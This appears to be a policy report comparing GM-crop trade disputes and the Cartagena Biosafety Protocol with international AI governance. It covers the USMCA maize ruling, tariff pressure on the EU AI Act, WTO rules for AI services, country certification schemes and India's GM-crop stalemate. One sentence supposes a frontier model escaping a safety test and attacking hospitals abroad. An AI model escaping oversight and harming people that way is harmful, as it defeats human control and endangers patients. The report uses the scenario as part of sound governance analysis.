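The panel reported on 20 December 2024, and the United States won all seven of its claims. Mexico had not based its measures on a suitable risk assessment. It had argued that foreign safety studies might not apply to Mexicans, who eat far more maize than other people, often in minimally processed form. Zambia's defenders had made a similar argument about relief maize. Mexico's argument was a sensible reason to carry out its own study, but it could not replace one. The panel accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine and suggested that it address them through a proper assessment.

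Mexico's economy ministry disagreed with the ruling and said the measures protected public health and indigenous peoples' rights. But the ministry promised to comply and called the dispute system a key part of the agreement, according to Opportimes, a Mexican business news site. Mexico had used that system to win a case against the United States about car parts, and a government that expects to bring its own cases has a reason to comply when it loses.

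Mexico reversed course quickly. USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute* (2025) records that by 6 February Mexico had declared both sets of measures ineffective. Tariffs may have contributed. President Trump had ordered a 25% tariff on Mexican goods on 1 February and suspended it two days later, so Mexico had an unusually strong reason to avoid another dispute. But even before Trump took office, Mexico had promised to respect the ruling, which suggests that it would have complied without the threat.

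Mexico also gave up little by complying. In 2024, while the limits were still in place, it was the largest foreign buyer of American maize, with purchases worth $5.6 billion. The ruling removed a threat to this existing trade.

### Planting and the Mexican constitution

Mexico amended its constitution less than six weeks after cancelling the import limits. Diario Oficial's *Decreto por el que se reforman y adicionan diversas disposiciones* (2025), published on 17 March, calls maize an element of national identity. It requires maize cultivation to be free of genetic modifications made with techniques that overcome the natural barriers to reproduction or recombination, "such as transgenics".

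López Obrador had proposed a wider amendment in February 2024 that would also have banned modified maize for human consumption. *Mexico Enacts Constitutional Amendment on the Protection of Native Corn* (Otero Arnaiz, 2025), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, describes how the proposal changed. The version that President Claudia Sheinbaum sent to Congress in January 2025, after the panel's decision, covered planting but not imports or consumption. A revised draft in February added a requirement that the authorities evaluate any other use of modified maize to ensure it did not threaten health, biosafety or the country's "biocultural heritage".

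Otero Arnaiz points out that this leaves the status of imported grain unclear. A future government could use the clause to restrict imports again, though it would still have to produce the risk assessment that Mexico lacked in 2024. The amendment also made the court-ordered ban on planting permanent. American maize farmers had little reason to object, since the ban keeps the seed from their Mexican competitors, but the companies that sell the seed lost more.

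### Legal victories without demand or consent

In both disputes, the panels could rule only on what governments had formally done. The EU had to process applications, and Mexico had to cancel parts of a decree. But a modified crop reaches a field only if a company offers it, a farmer buys it and somebody will buy the harvest, and the panels could not order any of them to do so.

Where buyers already wanted the product, as with European soya and Mexican feed maize, removing a legal barrier protected a large trade. Amflora, by contrast, had permission but not enough support. Opponents could also replace a vulnerable measure with one that was easier to defend, as the EU did with its 2015 law and Mexico with its constitutional amendment. An outside ruling may have strengthened opponents' case at home, because they could present it as an attack on national choice. Sheinbaum's amendment passed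 within two months of its introduction, though popular support for native maize was much older than the dispute.

The exporters still benefited from winning their cases. Without the threat of further cases, Mexico might have extended its ban to feed, and the EU might have processed imports even more slowly. Trade litigation will probably keep existing markets open more often than it creates new ones.

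### Tariff threats against digital and AI rules

Panels heard evidence on the complaints against Europe and Mexico and explained their decisions. Since 2025, the United States has mostly applied pressure over foreign AI and digital rules without going through such panels. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies. Most of the disputed measures concern online advertising, social media and competition, but the threats are broad enough to cover AI laws.

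Canada gave way first, dropping its tax on large digital companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it on 27 June 2025, and just before the first payments were due. The concession did not secure lasting goodwill. Trump ended talks again in October over a Canadian television advertisement that criticised tariffs.

Smaller partners accepted written limits. In an October 2025 agreement, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, and to consult the United States before signing a digital trade agreement with another country that would jeopardise essential American interests. An AI safety treaty is probably not a digital trade agreement, but such a clause could still discourage a government from joining one. South Korea agreed in November that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies, but its general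 AI law still took effect in January 2026, with a grace period before any fines.

The EU made concessions on trade but defended its right to regulate. In a joint statement with the United States on 21 August 2025, the EU confirmed that it would not charge internet companies for using its networks, and both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Four days later Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations. The Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. In November the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel tariffs to looser digital rules. In December the US trade office named European firms that could face restrictions in return, including the AI developer Mistral.

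The EU began to soften the AI Act after the earlier threats but before those two. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by up to 16 months. More than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, had asked for a delay that summer, and the technical standards that companies needed were late, so the tariffs alone probably don't explain the proposal. American pressure may have strengthened the companies' case.

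The duties on general-purpose models provide a better test, because they fall mainly on American developers. The EU did not postpone them, and its power to enforce them began on schedule in August 2026. By December the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. So far the threats have not removed the part of the law that matters most for frontier models. Fining an American developer or restricting its model would be a harder test.

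The tariff threats now have a weaker legal basis. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. The president can still impose tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, but only after an investigation into unfair foreign practices, so threats take longer to carry out.

### Trade rules for AI services and software

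If the United States brought a case against an AI law, it could not use the provision that defeated Europe's national bans, because that provision is in the SPS Agreement, which covers risks such as pests, diseases and toxins in food, not AI. No WTO agreement requires a government to base an AI law on a scientific risk assessment.

The trade rules that apply to AI depend on how it reaches the customer. When a company runs a model on its own servers and sells access from abroad, it provides a service, which falls under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). A robot or medical device that contains AI is a good, so the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade applies. That agreement forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. Governments have never settled whether software that a customer downloads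 is a good or a service.

Under GATS, many of a government's duties depend on which sectors it has promised to open. The best guide to a ban is Antigua and Barbuda's case against the United States over online gambling. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the United States had promised to open this sector, and that a complete ban amounted to a quota of zero. If a country with similar promises on computer services refused to admit a foreign AI model, a panel might treat the refusal the same way. The country could defend the ban as necessary to protect public order, or human life or health. It would then need evidence of the danger, though not the formal assessment that the SPS Agreement requires.

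The AI Act would be easier to defend than a ban, because it allows companies to sell models that meet its conditions and applies the same duties to European developers. The United States would have to show that the law treats American companies worse in practice, and the fact that most of the largest models are American would not help its case.

Antigua gained little from winning its case. The United States withdrew its trade commitment on gambling and kept most of its restrictions. The WTO allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year, which is negligible for the American economy. A small country that won a case about access to AI services could expect a similar result.

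Some newer trade agreements deal with software directly. The USMCA bars governments from demanding a program's source code, or the algorithm in it, as a condition of sale, but regulators may still demand access for a specific investigation or inspection. That exception would probably cover a rule that let inspectors examine a particular model after an incident. It would be hard to apply to a rule that required every developer to hand over its model's code before release.

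### Whether a security exception changes the outcome

Trade agreements also let governments depart from the rules to protect their essential security. In GATS, this exception covers services that supply the armed forces and action taken in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". A government could use it to keep a foreign model out of its military. The exception would fit an ordinary consumer-safety rule for chatbots poorly, and the government would do better to defend such a rule under the exceptions for public order and health.

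Governments do not have complete freedom to decide what counts as security. In a 2019 case about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory, a WTO panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the measures were plausibly connected to it. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine clearly qualified as an emergency. In 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium were a security matter, and the United States denied their authority to judge this. The USMCA's security exception is broader and does not list the circumstances in which a government may use it.

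A security exception can therefore change who wins a case, but it is much less likely to change what happens afterwards. Since December 2019 the WTO has had no working Appellate Body, because the United States has blocked the appointment of its members. Unless both sides have agreed to another way of appealing, the loser can stop a ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. The exception also gives no protection from a country that imposes tariffs without waiting for a ruling. The EU can respond to such tariffs under a 2023 law that allows it to restrict trade, investment and services from a country that tries to coerce it, but it did not use this law in 2025.

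Trade pressure could also have a larger effect on AI than it had on European farming. European companies and households already use American AI, so if the EU dropped a rule on frontier models, the less restricted models could reach them almost at once. Because Europeans want these products, American developers can also put pressure on the EU by withholding them, which seed companies could not do. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its AI models from the EU and blamed the unpredictability of European regulators.

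## The United States outside the treaty

The United States has never joined the Protocol, but it helped write the text, and its exporters have to obey the laws other countries passed under it. Its absence weakened the regime less than one might expect, but would weaken an agreement on frontier models far more.

### Why the Senate never voted

Under Article 32 of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a state can join a protocol only if it also belongs to the Convention. The United States has signed the Convention but not ratified it, so no president can bring the country into the Protocol unless the Senate first approves the Convention.

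President George H. W. Bush refused to sign the Convention in 1992, objecting to its terms on patents, funding and biotechnology. President Clinton signed it a year later and asked the Senate to attach seven statements of how the United States understood the text. These satisfied the drug and biotechnology companies, which then supported ratification. In a speech to the Senate, *Convention on Biological Diversity*, Pell (1994) reports that the Foreign Relations Committee, which he chaired, approved the Convention by 16 votes to 3 and that no witness had testified against it.

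A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block one when all 100 vote. In August 1994, 35 senators wrote to the majority leader asking for a delay. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Biological Diversity Treaty* (1995) says that the administration answered their questions and several interest groups withdrew their objections, but too little of the session remained for a vote. Republicans won the Senate that November. Jesse Helms, one of the Convention's main opponents, became chairman of the committee, and the Convention has never reached a vote.

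*Opposing Consideration of the Convention on Bio-Diversity* (Hutchison, 1994) sets out the opponents' case, with statements from several other senators. They feared limits on ranching and private land, and they disliked a treaty that allowed no reservations. Some of the campaign against it was absurd, such as the claim, mentioned by Pell, that the treaty would force Americans to worship nature. But the senators fairly objected to voting before governments had settled the details, since the Convention left its funding arrangements to a later meeting. An AI treaty that postponed its hardest questions would give senators the same reason to delay a vote.

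The United States could not join the Protocol because the Senate never approved the Convention, but its interests as an exporter would probably have kept it out anyway. The biotechnology industry's trade association endorsed the Convention, but in the same letter it asked for an assurance that the government would oppose any biosafety protocol. Canada and Argentina are stronger evidence. Both belong to the Convention and signed the Protocol, so they are free to ratify it, but the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol* shows that neither has. Of the six exporters in the Miami Group, only Uruguay has joined, in 2011.

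### Influence without a vote

The senators who opposed the Convention expected the United States to have influence without joining. Helms pointed out that non-members could attend as observers, and that the United States planned to contribute $420 million over five years. Hutchison thought other governments would listen to the United States because it was the largest donor to the GEF, the fund that was to finance the Convention.

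The Protocol negotiations largely proved them right. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank critical of the exporters, the United States sent the largest government delegation. *Regulating biotech trade* (Falkner 2000) adds that other governments admitted the Americans to the informal talks because the United States dominated the industry and led the exporting countries. The American government and its biotechnology companies had wanted to take part, hoping for more influence than they had in 1992, when the United States rejected the Convention. Its lack of a vote mattered little because delegates worked by consensus, and the other members of the Miami Group could object on their own behalf.

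The final text gave the United States much of what it wanted. Grain was exempt from the consent procedure, exporters did not have to separate modified grain from other grain, and the preamble preserved existing trade rights. Five other exporting countries had asked for similar things, so we can't credit all of this to the United States. The Congressional Research Service's 2001 *Biosafety Protocol for Genetically Modified Organisms* reports that many in the Clinton administration thought American actions had been crucial. They also acknowledged that staying outside the Convention had reduced American influence over its decision-making bodies.

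That disadvantage grew once the Protocol was in force, because only parties could decide how to fill the gaps in it. The exporters tried to act before the parties did. Third World Network's *Trilateral Agreement a Pre-emptive Strike by Exporting Countries* (2004) describes two meetings that the United States, Canada and Argentina organised in March and June 2003 to agree on a common approach to the papers that accompany grain. The United States, Canada and Mexico's *Documentation Requirements for Living Modified Organisms* followed later that year. It let a buyer and seller agree to treat a cargo as unmodified, and so leave out the "may contain" statement, if at least 95% of the cargo was unmodified. Mexico was already a party to the Protocol, so it was applying lenient rules before the parties had agreed on their own.

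However, the parties also disagreed among themselves, and a country's trade was a better guide to its position than whether it had joined the treaty. At the parties' 2005 meeting, two members that export agricultural goods, Brazil and New Zealand, blocked stricter rules on these papers.

### Article 24 and importers' laws

Article 24 requires trade between parties and non-parties to be "consistent with the objective of this Protocol", which is broadly to keep the movement and use of living modified organisms safe. The article does not forbid any trade, and it allows parties to make separate agreements with non-parties. Parties must also encourage non-parties to join and to send information to the Clearing-House.

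Some other environmental treaties are much stricter about trade with non-members. The Basel Convention generally bars its members from trading hazardous waste with them. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, banned trade in those chemicals with non-members. The ban was one reason every UN member eventually joined. But the United States and Western Europe, which made most of the chemicals, supported the protocol from the start, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers. A similar ban in the biosafety treaty would have cut its members off from American, Canadian and Argentine grain, which livestock farmers in Europe and Japan needed.

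Article 24 also leaves a gap in the protection for countries that import seed. The duty to notify an importing country before the first shipment falls on the "Party of export", so it does not bind the United States. American seed companies must still obey the importing country's biosafety law if it has one, as the US State Department told exporters to expect in a July 2003 fact sheet. A country without such a law has much less certain protection against seed from the world's largest grower, which gave poorer parties another reason to legislate.

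An importing country's law can cost exporters a lot of money. In November 2013 Chinese inspectors began rejecting American maize that contained MIR162, an insect-resistant variety that the United States had approved in 2010 and China had not. Traders could not reliably keep it out of bulk cargoes. American farmers and grain companies sued Syngenta, which had sold the seed before China approved it, and in 2017 Syngenta agreed to pay them about $1.5 billion. China could enforce its law even though the United States was not a party to the treaty, because the ships had to unload in Chinese ports. A country that bought less maize would have had far less effect on what American farmers planted.

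### What the regime lost

The American absence cost the regime some money. Parties pay for the Protocol's secretariat on the UN's scale of contributions, under which the United States would owe the largest share as a party. But the United States helped pay for national biosafety frameworks through its contributions to the Global Environment Facility (GEF).

The loss of data was also small, because American regulators publish their reviews of modified crops and the United States has voluntarily posted decisions to the Clearing-House. The United States could stop posting them without breaking any obligation.

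The US absence did more harm to the Protocol's legal authority. The WTO panel in the European case did not take the treaty into account because not every WTO member had joined it. The United States, the largest exporter, could therefore challenge a party's restrictions under trade law, and the party could not rely on the Protocol in its defence.

The United States, Argentina and Canada are outside the treaty, and together they had about 57% of the world's genetically modified crop area in 2019, according to ISAAA. This gap in coverage matters less than its size suggests, because these countries concern the Protocol mainly as exporters, and importers can regulate their cargoes on arrival. Their absence also did not stop most other governments from joining, although the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026) shows no new party since Sierra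 Leone in 2020.

The United States has also used trade agreements to influence countries that belong to the Protocol. In the "Phase One" agreement of January 2020, China promised to decide whether to approve modified crops for animal feed or processing within 24 months on average. The agricultural biotechnology section of the USMCA, the North American trade agreement that took effect that July, requires governments that have an approval procedure to accept applications year-round, but does not require them to approve any. It also sets out how to handle cargoes with traces of an unapproved crop.

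These clauses have had limited effect. The US trade office has complained that China did not keep all its promises on biotechnology, and Mexico issued its first decree against modified maize only six months after the USMCA came into force. Still, such agreements let the United States trade concessions on biotechnology for concessions on other goods, which it could not do under the Protocol.

### American and Chinese positions on AI agreements

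American policy on international AI agreements has changed with the presidency. Under President Biden, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. In March 2024, the United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI. In February 2025, three weeks after President Trump took office, the United States refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. Britain also refused, but about 60 other countries signed, including China and India. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The declaration created no legal duties, so avoiding binding rules cannot have been the only reason for the American refusal.

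That September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. But the administration does not oppose every international check on technology. The week Kratsios spoke, Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

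Several American companies signed the Paris Call of November 2026, although neither the United States nor China did. Companies may therefore accept international standards that their own government rejects, much as American grain traders follow Chinese import rules. But the traders have a stronger reason to comply, because they can lose a cargo if they ignore the rules, whereas an AI company that drops a voluntary promise may lose only some goodwill.

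China's position in the two regimes reflects what it imports and exports. It negotiated the Protocol alongside other developing countries and became a party in 2005. It imported huge amounts of soya, and the treaty supported its right to control imports. In AI, China is one of the two leading developers, and its companies publish models that people around the world download. It has supported UN talks, signed the 2025 Paris declaration and proposed an international organisation of its own, but none of this has yet required a Chinese company to let outsiders test a model before release. China may have had other reasons to stay out of the Paris Call, such as its preference for the UN. Still, its membership of the Protocol is weak evidence of whether it would accept limits on a technology it exports.

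The United States and China can agree on narrow points. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This did not require a treaty, so the Senate did not vote on it. A future president could make other agreements in the same way, but a successor could abandon them. For example, the United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice.

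### Rules that omit the main developers

Suppose a hundred countries, not including the United States and China, agreed that nobody could train a model above a certain size without outside safety tests. The rule would bind a few companies, such as Mistral in France, while most of the largest training runs continued as before. If an American or Chinese model escaped from a test and attacked hospitals abroad, the countries that had signed would be no safer than the rest.

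Each new party to the Protocol could protect its own fields by refusing modified seed, but a rule on frontier training would provide most of its protection only once the last major developer accepted it. An agreement that included only one of the two leading countries would still reduce the number of dangerous training runs, but that country's government would worry about helping the other get ahead.

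An agreement without the main developers would still give some protection. Members could limit which AI systems their banks and hospitals use, demand incident reports from companies that sell to them, and prepare together for attacks. Some also control supplies that the developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Grain importers never had such power over American farms. But the Netherlands and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to use this power against American companies.

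A country outside a treaty can also have its own rules. American agencies reviewed modified crops throughout the years the United States stayed out of the Protocol. For AI, a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Such a law applies where companies train their models, so it can protect foreigners as well as Americans. However, foreign governments have no say in it, and the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws.

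### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a much stronger version of Article 24. An international AI organisation would set minimum safety standards and certify countries, rather than companies or models. To earn a certificate, a country would need suitable laws and the ability to enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

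The standards could require governments to license large models, the companies that train them, and the data centres where they train them. As examples, the proposal suggests covering data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips and models trained with more than 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. If a country lacked the staff to inspect its companies, the organisation could inspect them on its behalf. This would avoid a common failure of the biosafety frameworks, which called for small governments to set up expert committees they could not fill.

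The model is civil aviation, where a UN agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines. If American regulators find that a country falls short of the agency's standards, they can bar its airlines from flying to the United States. The UN agency does not need to punish anyone, because airlines want access to the American market.

Most trade sanctions are weak because each government would rather leave the cost of imposing them to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country would lose its certificate if it kept trading freely with outsiders. They also cite research that found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. That finding is encouraging, but governments may agree to such enforcement mainly when they already intend to comply.

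The proposal acknowledges several difficulties. Governments would first have to agree on minimum standards. Inspectors might learn technical secrets and pass them to rivals, so the plan leaves inspection of the leading companies to their own governments. Powerful states have less common ground on AI than on aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons. If a large market left the scheme, others might follow.

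The import ban would also be hard to apply. The paper acknowledges that software is hard to control, and by 2026 companies use AI to design and program so many goods that customs officers could not trace its use through every supply chain. A ban limited to AI models and services would be more practical, but an excluded country could still challenge it at the WTO, where the members imposing it would have to defend excluding a safe model because of its country of origin.

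Certification would work best against a small country that tried to attract developers with lax rules. Other countries could easily do without its AI products, and it would badly need their chips. If the United States were the uncertified country, members would have to give up many of the best models and much of the software built on them, and American companies also design most of the chips. Parties to the Protocol never faced a choice like this, because Article 24 let them keep buying American grain.

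The scheme would be far more powerful if the United States joined, as aviation shows. It would not necessarily need a treaty, since each country could enforce the standards through its own laws. Without a treaty, 34 senators could not block the scheme as they could the Convention. Congress might still have to pass a licensing law for AI companies, and the administration would have to accept an international body's judgement of American regulation, which is close to what Kratsios rejected at the UN.

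## How modified crops stalled in India

India approved its first modified crop, an insect-resistant cotton, in April 2002 and ratified the Protocol nine months later. In December 2026 cotton was still the only modified crop that Indian farmers could legally grow for sale. Many countries in UNEP's framework project had few scientists and no applications to decide on, but India had plenty of both. Its public universities helped develop the two food crops that stalled. Several authorities could each stop those crops, and most of them had their powers before India joined the Protocol.

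### Who can stop a crop

The government issued the basic rules in 1989 under an environmental protection act of 1986. As the Supreme Court of India's *Gene Campaign & Anr. v. Union of India & Ors* (2024) explains, they forbid anyone to import, make or use a genetically engineered organism without approval from a central committee in the environment ministry. The committee can attach conditions, and its first approval of a crop lasts four years at most. A crop therefore stayed off Indian farms if the committee did not answer the application, long before the Protocol created a similar default for imported seed.

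The environment minister's power is less clear. The 1986 act lets the central government issue binding directions to protect the environment, but the 1989 rules leave the decision on a crop to the committee. In February 2010 the minister blocked a crop that the committee had cleared. That July the government renamed the committee from the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee to the Genetic Engineering Appraisal Committee, which suggested it would now mainly give advice.

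State governments gained a veto over field trials in 2011, when the central committee began requiring applicants to obtain a no-objection certificate from each state where they wanted to run a trial. Agriculture is a state responsibility under India's constitution. A crop needs trials in the regions where farmers will grow it, so a few unwilling states can prevent a developer from collecting the data the committee demands. In 2022 Haryana gave the seed company Mahyco a certificate for a herbicide-tolerant cotton. Mukherjee reports in *Procedural issues continue to hinder commercialisation of GM crops in India* that some people saw even this small step as significant.

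The Supreme Court can also intervene, because citizens may petition it directly to protect their constitutional rights. In 1996 it made the strong form of the precautionary principle part of Indian law, placing the burden of proof on the developer. Petitions about modified crops reached the court in 2004 and 2005. In September 2006 it ordered the committee to withhold approvals, and in May 2007 it relaxed the order for cotton. It also set details that a regulator would normally decide, such as a gap of at least 200 metres between trial plots and neighbouring fields of the same crop. In 2012 it appointed its own panel of experts, most of whom advised against herbicide-tolerant crops.

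In 2013 the government introduced a bill to create a single regulator run by scientists. Critics objected that the new body would come under the science ministry, which also promoted biotechnology, and that states would lose influence. The bill lapsed when parliament's term ended in 2014. It would have simplified approvals, but citizens could still have challenged the new regulator in the Supreme Court.

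### Insect-resistant cotton

Farmers were growing insect-resistant cotton before the government approved it. In 2001 officials found an unauthorised variety in Gujarat that contained the American company Monsanto's insecticide gene. *Agricultural biotechnology in India* (2005) reports that farmers openly crossed it with other varieties, while Monsanto and its Indian partner Mahyco complained that a local seed company had "stolen" the gene. The committee ordered the crop destroyed, but the order had little effect. When the committee approved Mahyco's own varieties a few months later, it was unlikely to be able to keep the gene out of Indian fields.

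The approved cotton spread quickly and made up 95% of India's cotton in the year to July 2023, according to ISAAA's *GAIN Report Presents GM Crop Updates in India* (2024). Jonas Kathage and Matin Qaim surveyed more than 500 farms repeatedly between 2002 and 2008 and estimated that the trait raised yields by 24% and profits by 50%. Comparing the same farms over time let them control for fixed differences between adopters and non-adopters. In *Welfare Gains from Application of First Generation Biotechnology in Indian Agriculture* (2014), Ramasundaram, Suresh and colleagues estimated the total benefit from 2002 to 2015 at 220 billion rupees, with 85% going to farmers and the rest to seed companies.

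National cotton yields later fell, from 566 kilograms per hectare in 2013–14 to 436 in 2023–24, according to Next IAS's *UPSC Editorial Analysis 7 July 2025* (2025). The pink bollworm, one of the pests the modified cotton was meant to kill, had evolved resistance. A paper from India's cotton research institute, summarised in IASVN's *Experts Recommend Policy Strategies to Support Bt Cotton Adoption in India* (2025), accepts that the crop raised incomes and reduced pesticide use at first, but warns about stagnant yields and resistant pests. In 2020, Keshav Kranthi and Glenn Davis Stone argued that fertiliser and new insecticides explained much of the early rise in yields, and that farmers were by then spending more on insecticide than before the modified seed arrived.

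The farm surveys are better evidence than national figures that the trait worked in its early years, because national figures also reflect weather, fertiliser and prices. The surveys cannot show that the trait kept working. But most of the decline came after 2010, so it doesn't explain why the government stopped the next crop.

### Insect-resistant aubergine

Aubergine farmers in South Asia spray often against a caterpillar that bores into the fruit. Mahyco added the gene it had used in cotton to aubergine, and two public agricultural universities put it into local varieties. In October 2009 the committee cleared the crop for commercial planting.

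The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, did not accept the committee's decision as final. He held seven public meetings around the country and wrote to the states. Every state government that replied urged caution. On 9 February 2010 he announced a moratorium, citing disagreement among scientists, the lack of independent safety tests, India's many native aubergine varieties and the lack of any urgent need for the crop.

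Ramesh published his reasons for the moratorium, unlike the European governments that lost a WTO case over a freeze they had never formally announced. But he set no end date, saying the moratorium would last until independent studies satisfied both scientists and the public. Opponents could therefore prolong it just by remaining dissatisfied. The crop was still blocked nearly seventeen years later.

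### The same aubergine in Bangladesh

Bangladesh, also a party to the Protocol, approved four aubergine varieties with the same gene in October 2013. Mahyco supplied the gene, a public research institute bred the varieties, and USAID funded the work. The government strongly supported the crop, and Bangladesh has no states that could withhold consent for trials. *Southeast Asia split on embrace of biotech crops* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2023) describes a report in which the US Department of Agriculture contrasted Bangladesh's openness to biotechnology with India's indecision.

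Only twenty farmers grew the modified aubergine in the first season, and some lost plants to bacterial wilt, a disease the gene does not prevent. By 2018 about 27,000 farmers were growing it, still fewer than a fifth of the country's aubergine growers.

The best evidence on its effects comes from a 2017–18 trial in which Akhter Ahmed, John Hoddinott and colleagues randomly assigned 200 villages, with 1,200 farmers, to grow either a modified variety or the same variety without the gene. Both groups received training. The modified crop raised yields by about half, cut spending on pesticides by more than a third and more than doubled farmers' net revenue. Anthony Shelton and colleagues later surveyed about 390 farmers in five districts and found smaller gains of around 20% in both yield and revenue. The surveyed farmers had chosen their own seed, so those who grew the modified crop may have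 differed from the rest in other ways. Shelton also led a project that promoted the crop.

The randomised trial is evidence that the gene itself caused the gains, but it covered one variety in one season. The borer could evolve resistance, as the bollworm did in Indian cotton. Still, the same pest attacks aubergines in India, so the moratorium probably cost Indian growers some income and exposed them to more insecticide. Ramesh could not have known the size of these losses in 2010, but later ministers could have used the Bangladeshi results to review his decision.

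### Modified mustard

Mustard supplies cooking oil, and India imports an estimated 65% of the edible oil it needs, according to *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026). Hybrid seed could raise yields, but a mustard flower usually pollinates itself, so breeders struggle to cross varieties on a large scale. Scientists at the University of Delhi solved this with two bacterial genes. One stops a parent plant from making pollen, and the other restores fertility in its offspring. A third gene protects the plants from the weedkiller glufosinate, so seed producers can use it to help remove unwanted plants.

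The Supreme Court allowed experimental planting in 2006, and trials in Rajasthan were approved in 2010. The committee recommended release in May 2017, but reconsidered in March 2018 and asked for more data, including studies on honeybees. In October 2022, after a new expert panel reviewed the evidence on bees, the committee again recommended release, without the field studies. The ministry accepted the recommendation within a week. The approval banned farmers from using herbicide on the crop and was valid for four years.

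Mishra, Kumar and Mukherjee report in *SC orders status quo on sowing of GM mustard* that on 3 November the court told the government not to allow planting for the time being. The government's lawyers said the government had followed the law. According to LiveLaw's *Hearing Left Unfinished Because Of Impending Retirement Of SC Judge*, the attorney-general argued that officials had largely resolved the concerns about the crop. The judge then retired, so the hearings had to start again before a new bench.

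On 23 July 2024 the two judges disagreed. Justice B.V. Nagarathna would have cancelled the approval. She found that the committee had given no reason for dropping its demand for bee studies, had not determined whether the mustard counted as a herbicide-tolerant crop, and had relied on an expert report based entirely on foreign research. No representative of the health ministry's medical research council had attended the decisive meeting, and the central government had not consulted the states that grow mustard.

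Justice Sanjay Karol would have upheld the approval. He thought the committee had reached a reasoned decision and that judges were poorly placed to weigh the science. He also argued that field testing under safeguards was consistent with precaution, since nobody can learn how a plant affects its surroundings without growing it outdoors.

Karol's argument about outdoor testing is strong, but it does not rebut Nagarathna's complaint that the committee asked for a particular test and then went ahead without it. She also held that the rules gave the environment ministry no part in approving a crop. That would cast doubt on Ramesh's aubergine moratorium as much as on the ministry's acceptance of the mustard, though the 1986 act might still have given him the authority to impose the moratorium.

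The Protocol had a minor role in the case. The petitioners wanted India's risk assessments to comply with it. The official summary of Nagarathna's opinion cites Article 26 as a binding duty to assess risk, but the article only allows governments to consider certain socio-economic effects. Her objections to the committee's procedure do not depend on the Protocol.

Both judges told the government to write a national policy on modified crops. Bar and Bench, a legal news site, reports that they expected the policy within four months and referred the mustard dispute to a larger bench. In March 2025 three judges postponed the hearing to 15 April, according to LawChakra's *Supreme Court Delays Hearing on GM Mustard Case Until April 15*. No final judgment appears to have followed. In February 2026 a panel of ministers began reviewing modified food crops, particularly the mustard trials, but by early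 December it had not cleared the crop for commercial planting. The 2022 approval had a four-year term that would have ended in October 2026, while the dispute was still unresolved.

### Seed control, diversity and testing

Opponents of modified crops in India include both environmental campaigners on the left and Hindu nationalists close to the governing party, which helps explain why the resistance has survived changes of government. In June 2026 a farmers' union from the nationalist movement demanded that the government withdraw its approval of insect-resistant cotton, according to Organiser's *Bharatiya Kisan Sangh demands centre to de-notify BT Cotton* (2026).

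Many opponents fear that a few companies will control seed. OFI Magazine's *India remains undecided on genetically engineered crops* reports that campaigners warn farmers about multinational monopolies. Cotton partly supports this concern, since nearly all of the modified crop came to depend on Monsanto's genes and most of it is grown from hybrid seed, which farmers have to buy again each year to keep its full yield. The estimate that farmers received most of the financial gains partly answers the concern, though it covers years when the trait still worked well. The concern applies less to modified mustard, which a public university developed, although farmers would still need new hybrid seed every year. Growers of modified aubergine in Bangladesh can save their own seed.

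The concern about diversity is that modified plants will cross with local varieties or displace them. Geneticists doubt that mustard originated in India, and a 2021 study traced it to West Asia, although Nagarathna said nobody could doubt its Indian origin. Wherever the crops originated, India has many varieties of mustard and aubergine, and a seed that yields much more can displace them even without crossing. Modern conventional seed can do the same, so this is partly an objection to plant breeding in general.

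Critics of the testing have a better case. Navdanya International, which campaigns for native seed, objects in *The failure of GMO Bt cotton* that Monsanto and Mahyco began cotton trials at 40 sites in 1998 without the central committee's approval. The university compared its mustard hybrid mainly with Varuna, an old variety, and found that the hybrid yielded about 28% more. Opponents wanted a comparison with newer conventional hybrids. That would have been a fairer test of the benefit to farmers, though it has no bearing on safety.

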